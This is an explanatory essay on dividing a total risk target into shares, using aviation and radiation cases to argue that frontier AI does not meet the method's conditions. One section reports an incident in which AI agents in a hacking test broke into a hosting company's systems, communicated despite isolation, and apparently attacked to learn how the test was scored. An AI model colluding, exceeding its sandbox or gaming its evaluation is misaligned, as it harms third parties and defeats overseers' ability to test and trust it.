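# When a total risk target can be divided from the top down, and why frontier AI does not meet the conditions

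## What does it mean to divide a total risk target from the top down?

Top-down apportionment is a method for controlling a risk that comes from many sources. An authority first decides how much total risk it will accept from an activity, then gives each source a share to stay within. Engineers use the method for aircraft systems, and radiation-protection authorities use it for doses from several sites. Writers on AI policy have begun to use its vocabulary for the most capable AI systems, which a few competing companies build, but it is less clear whether the method itself can be applied to them.

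Risk here means how likely a harm is combined with how bad it would be, a definition that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes from international standards. Both parts matter, because few regulators would treat an accident that kills one person every year the same as one that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years, even though each has an expected toll of one death a year.

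A risk tolerance is the highest level of total risk, stated as likelihood and severity, that an authority or company accepts. To be usable, it must also specify a period, a territory and which harms count. The period matters because a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to nearly 5 percent over fifty years. No formula determines the right level. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that acceptable likelihoods range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. This 100,000-fold range reflects judgments about benefits, costs and caution as much as engineering.

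### The sum rule

A share is the part of the total that one source, company or activity may use. Apportionment is the act of dividing one limit on total risk into shares that together do not exceed it. Call the limit T and the shares s1, s2 and so on up to sn. The authority has to respect one rule:

s1 + s2 + … + sn ≤ T

Each holder of a share must then show that its actual risk is no greater than its share. For the first holder, this means showing that r1 is no greater than s1.

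Suppose that T is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a given catastrophe each year, and that ten holders get equal shares of 1 in 10,000. If all ten are at their limits and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10, or about 0.09996 percent, just under the 0.1 percent the authority set out to allow. The result is slightly lower because adding the ten risks counts a year with two catastrophes twice. The sum can therefore overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe but never understate it, as long as each figure describes the holder as it really operates, alongside the other nine.

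The scheme is attractive because nobody has to understand the whole. Each holder manages its own share, and the authority checks ten files. Shares need not be equal, and a prudent authority might hand out less than T and keep the rest in reserve, but the shares must not add up to more than T. If an eleventh holder also takes 1 in 10,000, they do, and the authority must either turn the newcomer away or cut everyone to 1 in 11,000. If one of the original ten runs at 5 in 10,000 while the others use their full shares, the total risk reaches 14 in 10,000. If the other nine use only half of theirs, the total is still within the limit, though no single holder could know that.

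Koessler and colleagues describe an example from rocket launches in the United States. Regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. To simplify licensing, they later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the overall strictness barely changed, but a launch could now offset a higher risk from one hazard with a lower risk from another. A launch with a toxic-release risk of 40 in a million and a debris risk of 10 in a million would have failed under the old limits but could pass under the new one.

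By the same arithmetic, the fewer scenarios a risk limit covers, the stricter it has to be, because it applies to a smaller part of the total risk. A limit for a single kind of AI misuse therefore has to be stricter than a limit for all AI misuse.

### Frontier AI and the harm to be limited

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models and systems that are among the most capable of their time, so a model at the frontier one year may no longer be there the next. Developers are the organisations that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

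To set a T for frontier AI, an authority must first say what it is trying to prevent. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage and losses above $1 billion. Injuries count toward the first threshold, so an incident that kills nobody but seriously injures 51 people qualifies, although people often shorten the threshold to "more than 50 deaths". AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

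The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that was already public in much the same form, and harm from lawful activity of the federal government. A thousand small frauds that cost $2 billion in total would not qualify unless they counted as one incident.

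The California definition describes severity well enough to be workable, but it addresses likelihood only through the words "foreseeable and material", so it is half of a risk tolerance. A complete tolerance would also limit the probability, such as to no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, from all frontier models together, of an incident that meets the definition. The statute does not set such a number.

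### Why developers use other thresholds

Regulators and developers mostly rely on quantities that are easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of limit by what each measures, and give each a different purpose.

A compute threshold is set on the number of calculations used to train a model. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Developers can forecast this number before training begins, but it is a crude guide to danger because compute only loosely predicts a model's abilities, which only loosely predict harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

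A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which specified safeguards become required. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm, such as security, access limits or monitoring. For instance, a developer might require strong filters and protection against theft before selling a model that can guide a novice through acquiring a biological weapon. Tests can roughly measure what a model can do, but not how many people want to misuse it, how competent those people are, or how well society has prepared.

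A risk threshold is a risk tolerance. It limits likelihood and severity directly, and is the only one of the three limits expressed in the units of T. In principle it is the ideal test of whether a developer should go ahead, but the risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgment, which are weakest for rare and extreme events. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on hostile groups. A company whose product launch depends on a low estimate also has a motive to produce one.

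Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use a risk threshold indirectly, to help set a capability threshold. A developer first states the risk threshold. It then builds risk models, which trace the steps from an AI model's capabilities to an eventual harm, and uses them to find the level of capability at which risk would pass the risk threshold unless safeguards were in place. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer makes its day-to-day decisions by testing the AI model's capabilities against it.

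A risk threshold is useful even if developers base everyday decisions on capabilities. It helps them set consistent capability thresholds across different kinds of harm. If they choose those thresholds without considering risk, they may tolerate far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, and nobody would notice, because capabilities in the two areas have no common measure. A company that has written down in advance how much risk is too much will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has is acceptable.

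Koessler and colleagues qualify this advice by saying that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them, while estimates remain unreliable. A developer might learn that one of its capability thresholds probably allows too much risk, and leave it unchanged because it has good grounds to distrust the estimate. That is sensible for a single company's internal policy, but it cannot work for shares of a total. If each of ten holders may set its share aside whenever it doubts the figures, the shares no longer limit the total risk.

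### The idea of a risk budget

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a quantified risk tolerance as a "budget" that developers may "spend" as they build models and can divide among different capabilities. It defines a tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. In principle, it says, regulators should set this tolerance through democratic procedures, much as US aviation authorities set the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Until regulators do so, the framework calls for each developer to set and publish its own tolerance.

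A developer can measure a model's ability and the strength of its safeguards. If it also sets a risk tolerance, it can use a risk model to calculate the minimum safeguards needed at that level of ability. Any two of ability, safeguards and tolerance determine the third, so a developer that states no tolerance still implies one by its choice of safeguards, though outsiders cannot easily work out what it is.

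This conflates society's tolerance, which covers all developers, with a developer's budget, which covers only one. Campos and colleagues give the example of a tolerance of no more than a 10 percent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If that limit applies to all language models together, it is a T that an authority could divide. If five developers each adopt it for their own models and each reach that limit, the chance of at least one such event rises to about 41 percent a year, assuming independence, even though every developer has kept within its budget. Publishing budgets is a step towards apportionment, but the budgets become shares of T only under the sum rule.

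### Whether anyone has stated a number

So far, developers have published little that could be added up to a total risk. In the most detailed check, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria. None of the developers states a risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability, and none documents a process for choosing a tolerance.

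Some developers give only part of a total risk target. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI names more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither gives the probability it would accept. Meta describes in words the outcomes it wants to prevent, in more detail than its peers do. Google DeepMind explicitly declines to attach risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, because it regards those thresholds as exploratory. Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers judge their risk relative to what competitors are doing. This is close to the opposite of working down from a total, because if every developer does it, their risks can all rise together.

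Some policies include numbers that a reader could mistake for tolerances. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks. A policy comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists xAI's figures. xAI's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These figures are test scores and don't indicate how likely a catastrophe is when a model passes.

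The twelve-developer study predates the third version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, but more recent evidence does not suggest that the position has changed much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and evidence up to early June 2026, still recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable, and that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral publish full safety frameworks.

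### What the method takes for granted

An authority could supply a missing number, but other gaps are harder to fill, because apportionment keeps the total within T only when certain preconditions about the hazard and its governance hold. People who discuss the method usually name four. First, someone must be able to list the sources, since any source without a share adds risk that is not counted against T. Second, one authority must control every share and have the power to refuse an eleventh holder or reduce the other ten shares. Third, holders must be able to measure their rates well enough to tell a risk just below the share from one well above it. Fourth, the sources must be roughly independent, so that one holder's figure stays accurate whatever the others do and a single fault does not affect several holders at once.

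Two more conditions tend to go unstated because the industries where the method succeeded met them from the start. The shares need a common unit, since a limit per model cannot be added to a limit per company. The system must also be stable enough that a share calculated for this year's hazard still fits next year's.

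## What made apportionment work for aircraft systems and radiation doses?

Campos and colleagues use aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours as their model for a society-wide risk tolerance. That limit applies separately to each way in which an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, and is a share of a total a hundred times larger. The limit's history is in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that a large aircraft's systems are safe enough.

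### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

British regulators set the limit on total risk, T, in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. Severe accidents at the time happened about once per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour. The regulators attributed roughly 10 percent of them to hazards in the design of aircraft systems, and reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours, which made T 10^-7 per hour. They left the other 90 percent out of the calculation. Much of it involves flight crews, whose performance is a significant factor in most accidents to large aircraft, according to *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the certification rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

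The limit of 10^-7 covered all catastrophic failure conditions together. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The FAA now counts it as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. To check the total, someone would have had to analyse every condition and add up the results, which the British authority found onerous and rather impractical. *AMJ 25.1309*, the counterpart to the American circular from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, explains that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the target until someone has analysed all of its systems together. The brake engineers, for example, would not know how much risk their system could contribute until the autopilot engineers had finished.

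The British authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The European regulators wrote that they had assumed the figure of a hundred catastrophic conditions "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 such conditions and each was at its limit, the total would be 3 × 10^-7, three times the target, and no analysis of a single condition would reveal the excess. The FAA's circular includes no step in which a manufacturer adds up the probabilities of its conditions and compares the sum with 10^-7. It also allows a calculated rate of up to 3 × 10^-9 for each condition to count as "on the order of" 10^-9, because data on component failures are imprecise.

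For small aircraft, the FAA did the same calculation with different inputs. Its 2011 guidance, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E*, takes as its starting point one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours, the historical rate for light single-engine aircraft flying in poor visibility. It again attributes 10 percent to systems, but assumes only about ten catastrophic conditions:

10^-4 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10^-6 per flight hour

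The share for each condition in small aircraft is a thousand times larger, mostly because small aircraft crashed more often to begin with. The FAA adds that a complex small aircraft with considerably more than ten catastrophic conditions may need a lower limit on each, so the share can be adjusted to the number of conditions. Elsewhere, the figure of a hundred conditions has become a convention. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the limit of 10^-9 to an assumed hundred conditions in a typical large aircraft, and reports that the European agency plans to apply the same limit to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities.

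### What the number does and does not promise

Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, or 90 million hours in all. A failure condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour would have about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring in the fleet. This roughly fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that the condition is not expected to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of the type. But the limit on each condition does not by itself ensure that the type will practically never crash because of its systems. If the type had a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, it would suffer about nine catastrophes.

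The FAA warns against reading the values as its goals or expectations for accident rates. It offers them only for judging "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. The circular does not define that phrase, but the phrase fits design mistakes much less well than worn pumps and broken wires, which fail at rates engineers can estimate. If experience shows that a failure condition can happen, a manufacturer also cannot rely only on a calculation that puts its probability below 10^-9.

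The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. Its new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardised the criteria for assessing systems on large aircraft and kept the British values. The FAA's reason was that aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. That record supports 10^-9 better than the original derivation did, but it is evidence for the whole method, of which the number is only one part.

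### How manufacturers build the list

Engineers build the list of failure conditions with a functional hazard assessment. They start from what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down on the runway or show the pilots their altitude, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They place each outcome in one of five classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The permitted rate falls as severity rises, from about 10^-5 per flight hour for a major condition to 10^-7 for a hazardous one and 10^-9 for a catastrophic one.

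Listing failures by function keeps the list short even when the equipment is complicated. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. The software may be complex, but its failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. Engineers can list these failures because they decided what the system was for.

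They must also consider functions in combination, because failure conditions that are each minor or major can be catastrophic together. No formal test shows that the list is complete. The FAA relies on experienced engineers, early discussion with the certifying authority and updates as the design develops. Engineers also work upwards from the parts, asking what each failure would do, but the FAA accepts that they cannot do this for every part of a modern microcircuit. One remedy it suggests is to assume that every failure of the unit causes the outcome they are worried about.

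### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, so a manufacturer cannot comply by relying on one extraordinarily reliable part. Engineers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree will not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception.

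This rule also makes the limit possible to check. One unit on a test bench would have to run for more than 110,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. But if a catastrophe requires at least two failures, each of them is far more common than the catastrophe, so engineers can estimate their rates from service records and multiply them. In the FAA's example, a hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present and a further failure happens once per million hours, so the two coincide at a rate of 10^-3 × 10^-6, or 10^-9 per hour.

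The multiplication is only correct if the failures are independent. Suppose that a tenth of those further failures come from a fire that also disables the part with the hidden fault. The catastrophe then happens about once in ten million hours, a hundred times as often as the share allows. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It treats two hydraulic pumps that one leak could disable as one pump, and if losing both would be catastrophic, it rejects the design, however low the calculated rate.

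The FAA describes three studies that test independence:

- A zonal safety analysis looks at each area of the aircraft in turn. Engineers check whether a fault in one piece of equipment could damage its neighbours, and how installation choices or maintenance errors could affect several systems at once.
- A particular risk analysis takes events from outside the systems, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning or a fire, and traces everything each event could damage.
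- A common mode analysis returns to the failures that engineers multiplied together and looks for a shared origin, including the same mistake in specification, manufacture or maintenance.

Some inputs are still missing, and the manufacturer has to compensate for them. The FAA lists probabilities that manufacturers may use without further justification, such as 1 in 100 flights for a headwind above 25 knots at take-off or landing. It lists no probability for air colder than −70 °C, so a manufacturer must treat such cold as certain unless it can justify a lower probability. Where critical data cannot be validated, the FAA wants extra caution in the analysis or the design, which the manufacturer may later relax if service records support doing so. Manufacturers do not assign probabilities to software errors, crew errors or evacuation equipment, which other requirements cover.

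### How radiation protection limits each source

Radiation authorities limit a dose rather than an accident rate. They measure it in sieverts, a unit that weights each exposure by the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the tissue it reaches. This common unit lets a regulator add the dose from radioactive gas released by one site to the dose from contaminated fish near another. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* updated the weights for radiation and tissue. The commission (ICRP) issues recommendations that inform national rules.

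The limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. A dose constraint is set below that limit and caps what a single source may contribute. The ICRP introduced constraints in 1990 largely for fairness, because a policy that keeps doses low for the population as a whole can still leave a few people near a site with a large dose. A constraint also leaves room for other sources, which makes it useful as a share of that limit.

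A lower constraint on each source leaves more room for other sources within the total limit of 1 mSv a year. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that earlier proposals set the constraint for the public at 0.3 mSv a year, but that the ICRP was moving towards 1 mSv. Three sources that each gave the same person 0.3 mSv would add up to 0.9 mSv, just under the limit. If the constraint were 1 mSv, one source could use up the whole limit, and two could give someone living near both twice the limit.

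An ICRP consultation draft that preceded the 2007 recommendations shows why the higher figure was less lax than it sounds. It presented its constraints as maximum values for a single dominant source. Under the draft, national authorities would normally choose lower values, though probably not ten times lower. Few people get large doses from several sites at once, because the material disperses with distance. The constraints therefore have to total no more than 1 mSv only for sources that can reach the same person, not for every source in the country. The national regulator has to identify those sources.

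Regulators can also check the total radiation dose directly, which they cannot do for an aircraft's total chance of catastrophe. *Radiation Protection of the Public and the Environment*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a "representative person", someone whose dose is typical of the more highly exposed members of the public. A regulator can estimate the dose that reaches this person through air, water and food, and compare the sum with 1 mSv. If the shares were too large, this check would reveal it.

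Adding doses is more useful because the harm is also treated as additive. For protection purposes, the ICRP assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose at low levels, with no safe threshold. An extra 0.1 mSv then adds the same risk whether a person has already received 0.2 mSv or 0.8 mSv, so one source does not make another more dangerous. The ICRP chose this model for practical use, and adding risks depends on it rather than following from how the unit works, as adding doses does.

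The authorities also control the sources. Operators need a registration or licence before they release radioactive material in significant amounts, and the IAEA's *Regulatory Control of Radioactive Discharges to the Environment* describes the conditions that regulators can attach. Under the IAEA's *Application of the Concept of Exemption*, a regulator can exempt a source from some or all controls if the doses it could cause are too small to justify them. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the ICRP was considering an exemption level of 0.01 mSv a year. A hundred sources at that level would have to reach the same person to use up the limit. Medical treatment and workers' exposure fall under separate rules, and natural background radiation has no operator to license.

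### Which conditions were indispensable

Neither case met all of the preconditions in full, so it matters which ones the regulators could replace with cautious assumptions.

Apportionment in both fields required good reason to believe that any source of risk missing from the list was small compared with the total. An aircraft manufacturer can believe this because it chose the aircraft's functions, and a radiation regulator can because a source too small to license can only deliver a small dose. The list itself did not strictly have to be complete. Aviation regulators guessed its length when they set each failure condition's share, and radiation regulators deliberately leave out small sources. A generous guess of a hundred failure conditions can make up for a few overlooked ones, but it does not protect against an unforeseen kind of failure that adds more risk than all the others together.

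Apportionment also worked without anyone measuring the final rate directly. Engineers calculate the 10^-9 figure from quantities they can measure, and use pessimistic values where they lack data. This works when there are only a few gaps. A manufacturer can treat extreme cold as certain and still get its aircraft approved, because the other figures in the calculation are low and well supported. If it had to assume the worst about every component, no aircraft would pass, and the calculation would no longer distinguish safe designs from dangerous ones.

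Independence matters most when engineers calculate the rate for each failure condition, which determines whether it stays within its share of the target. They multiply the probabilities of separate failures, and a hidden connection between those failures can make the result wrong by a factor of a hundred. Links between conditions do not affect the sum as long as each rate is correct. The FAA reduces the risk of error by treating doubtful cases as dependent, so manufacturers have to establish independence by moving wires apart and using different designs. They can do this because they control the layout of the aircraft.

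Nothing could substitute for control over the shares. That control is unusually strong in aviation because one manufacturer is responsible for the whole aircraft and one authority can refuse to certify it. The shares go to parts of a single aircraft, such as the brakes and the autopilot, rather than to competing companies that could reject them. An authority can set aside part of a total for sources it does not control, much as the British regulators left 90 percent of the accident rate outside their target for systems. But it has to know roughly how large that part is, and the part must not grow.

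Both cases also needed a unit that means the same thing for every source. A millisievert from a hospital's waste counts the same as one from a power station, and the probability of every failure condition on an aircraft can be expressed per flight hour. The unit also determines what the limit protects. Because aviation limits a rate, an airline that buys more aircraft does not use up anyone else's share, but the expected number of accidents rises with traffic. At a rate of 10^-7 per hour, one catastrophe is expected in ten million flight hours and ten in a hundred million. The radiation limit applies to the total dose each person receives, so a new site beside an old one uses up part of what the neighbours may receive.

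Apportionment stayed stable partly because of procedure. Manufacturers reassess an aircraft when they modify it, and the method has otherwise carried over from one generation of aircraft to the next with the same numbers. This was reasonable only because regulators could see how the aircraft performed. The hundred conditions were a guess, and so, roughly, was the 10 percent. If either had been badly wrong, there would have been crashes for investigators to study, each terrible but limited to one aircraft, and regulators could then have tightened the shares. An authority without such a record would have no way to find out that its guess was wrong, and if the harm it wanted to prevent were large enough, it would be unacceptable to wait for the first occurrence to reveal the mistake.

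## Can the ways frontier AI could cause a catastrophe be listed?

Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, a frontier AI developer has no fixed set of functions to check, because customers can use its product for almost anything. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast with nuclear and aerospace engineering, where engineers can usually specify in advance how things go wrong. The paper builds on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

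### What a usable list needs

The entries on a hazard list are usually pathways, each a causal chain from a hazard source to the harm, such as a novice following a chatbot's advice to make and release a pathogen. To support apportionment, the entries must together cover nearly all of the risk. They should not overlap, or the same danger will count against two shares. Someone must also be able to assess each entry well enough to tell whether its risk is within its share.

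These requirements are hard to meet all at once. A broad entry such as "attacks using AI" leaves out very little, but it covers both a government that builds autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf tool, and it is hard to see what evidence could support a single estimate for both. Narrow entries are easier to assess, but the authority needs many more of them and can miss catastrophes that fit none of them.

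Suppose that T is again a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and that the authority lists twenty pathways, each with a risk of 5 in 100,000:

20 × 5 × 10^-5 = 10^-3

Every pathway is within its share, and the authority approves all twenty files. If the list covers only half of the real risk, the true total is 2 × 10^-3, twice the limit. If it covers a tenth, the total is 10^-2, ten times the limit. The authority cannot tell from the files how much of the real risk the list covers.

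Tightening the twenty shares would not solve the problem. If the list covers half of the risk, the unlisted pathways alone come to 10^-3, which is all of T. If it covers a tenth, they come to nine times T, and the total would exceed T even if all twenty listed pathways were closed. Aviation regulators had accident records to show how much risk lay outside their target, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to show how much comes from unlisted pathways.

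Overlap between entries is a less dangerous mistake than a gap. If two entries at 5 × 10^-5 have half of their risk in common, their combined risk is 7.5 × 10^-5, and adding them overstates it as 10^-4. Twenty entries can overstate the total at most twentyfold, and only if they all describe the same danger, while the error from a gap has no limit. Still, an authority that counts a danger twice may forbid activity that would have fitted within T. Two assessors may also each leave the shared part to the other, so nobody assesses it.

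### Three attempts at a list

The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gathers risks that others have already described. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database's compilers collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and found that most fitted into 24 categories. These range from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons, job losses and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

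Many entries fit under the 24 headings, which is some evidence that the headings are reasonably complete. But it mainly shows that people who write about AI risk agree on what to discuss, and they may have read one another's work. A new danger can also fit under a broad heading without anyone having foreseen it.

The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues describe the set in their supplementary material as designed to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, but they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The compilers filed each risk under the most relevant heading, which keeps an entry from appearing twice in the database, but the dangers themselves still overlap. Some headings, such as "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", describe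 conditions that make other dangers more likely. If a developer rushed out a model under competitive pressure, a weak regulator let it through and a terrorist used it to build a weapon, the resulting catastrophe would fit at least four categories.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system instead of from dangers that people have already named. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries that breaks an accident into a chain of events and estimates the probability of each. As Jackson and colleagues summarise the approach, assessors work through four groups of "aspects":

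- capabilities, or what the system can do
- domain knowledge, or what it knows about fields such as chemistry
- affordances, or what its tools and access allow it to do
- impact domains, or the parts of the world it could harm

For each aspect, assessors ask what could go wrong if the system is very good at something, and if it is bad at it. They also consider how aspects combine, then trace pathways forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the features that would make it possible. They record likelihood and severity in broad bands, with the assumptions behind each.

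This is a better way to search than collecting familiar worries, because assessors have to consider aspects of the system that nobody has yet linked to a disaster. But it does not produce a complete list. Even thirty aspects form 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, and Wisakanto and colleagues describe their procedure as sampling the space of hazards. They add that an AI system can create paths to failure that standard diagrams of events do not contain, for example by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not expect. They conclude that no current method can fully guarantee safety, and advise assessors to leave an ample buffer for dangers nobody has imagined. The buffer would work much like the reserve an authority might hold back from T, but the authority would need some idea of how large to make it.

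The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting duties under the AI Act, requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI systems. They must also look for other risks that their own models could pose on a similar scale. This arrangement is sensible for supervising companies one at a time, because it sets a common minimum without treating the list as finished. It is less suitable for dividing a total risk target, because two developers could both search diligently and produce different lists, and a newly discovered risk would have no share until the authority reduced another share to make room for it.

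### Did the lists anticipate the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but hundreds of them communicated and took part. METR, which investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

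The Repository's categories already covered this kind of event. Its definitions, which Saeri and colleagues showed to experts in September 2025, included collusion between AI agents, AI systems able to carry out cyberattacks, and "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Wisakanto and colleagues had also warned that interactions between several AI systems could produce risks that are hard to predict by studying each system alone.

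But none of the 24 definitions mentions a safety test as a hazard source, and an authority would have needed an entry at that level of detail to limit the risk beforehand. It is also unclear which category's share the incident should count against, because it fits "multi-agent risks", "dangerous capabilities" and "AI misalignment" about equally well. It does not fit "weapons and cyberattacks", the most obvious heading, because Saeri and colleagues reserve that for cases where a person uses AI as a weapon. The lists gave people a good idea of what to watch for, but they are not enough for dividing a risk target into shares.

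### Estimates from an incomplete list

Anyone who models AI risk has to choose a few scenarios from a very large number. If those scenarios cover only part of the risk, the estimate will be too low. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants concluded that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the risk.

A lower bound on risk can help an authority compare safeguards or find the most dangerous pathways it knows about, but showing that a developer is within its share of the total risk target requires an upper bound. If a developer's share is 5 in 100,000 and its model of known pathways gives 3 in 100,000, the real risk could be 4 in 100,000 or 400 in 100,000.

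Jackson and colleagues found no objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. Cybersecurity is the best-documented area, with a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, but even there coverage is partial. No equivalent catalogue exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation or for loss of control. These findings reflect expert judgment, and nobody has measured what fraction of the risk current scenarios cover. Measuring that fraction would require already knowing the total risk, which the scenarios were meant to help determine.

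### Why 24 risks at 5 percent do not add up to a total

Saeri and colleagues used the Repository's 24 categories to survey 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, the experts were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur from" a named risk between 2025 and 2030, assuming that governments and organisations carried on as usual. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

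On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. When asked to assume that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they still gave every category at least a 5 percent chance. That 5 percent figure covers five years rather than a single year.

If these were separate shares of a total probability, the total would be at least 24 × 5 percent, or 120 percent, which is impossible. The actual sum is about 159 percent or more, because Saeri and colleagues report seven categories at between 7 and 12 percent. The experts' answers are still consistent, because the probabilities of events that can happen together can add up to more than 100 percent. The sum is the average number of events to expect. A sum of 120 percent means that, on average, 1.2 categories would produce a catastrophe by 2030, with any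 catastrophe that belongs to several categories counted once in each.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how often catastrophes in different categories occur together. If each of the 24 categories had exactly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 5 percent if they always occurred together, about 71 percent (1 − 0.95^24) if they were independent, and 100 percent if they coincided as rarely as possible. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, so the survey does not show which figure is closest, but they warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

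The figures also come from different groups of people, because experts rated only the categories they knew about. The number of raters per category ranged from 34 to 163. Raters may have had different events in mind, and some may have been thinking of deaths while others were thinking of money. The survey also covered AI in general, including environmental damage from data centres and the effects of automation on jobs, which would be outside a limit on single incidents like those in California's definition.

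Rescaling the survey's estimates to add up to T would not make the categories separate. An authority could divide each category's estimate by the sum of the estimates and multiply by T, but it would still not know whether to count an AI-assisted biological attack under weapons, dangerous capabilities or both. A single safeguard against such attacks would also lower the risk in several categories at once. The overlap matters much less for the survey's own purpose, which was to set priorities among risks.

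### Would it be easier to list outcomes?

An AI system may be able to contribute to a catastrophe in endless ways, but there are far fewer kinds of catastrophe. An authority could therefore list end states instead of causes, such as mass death from disease, a chemical release, the collapse of power or water supplies, and financial ruin. If it added a final class called "other" and put any event that fits more than one class in the first that applies, every possible catastrophe would belong to exactly one class.

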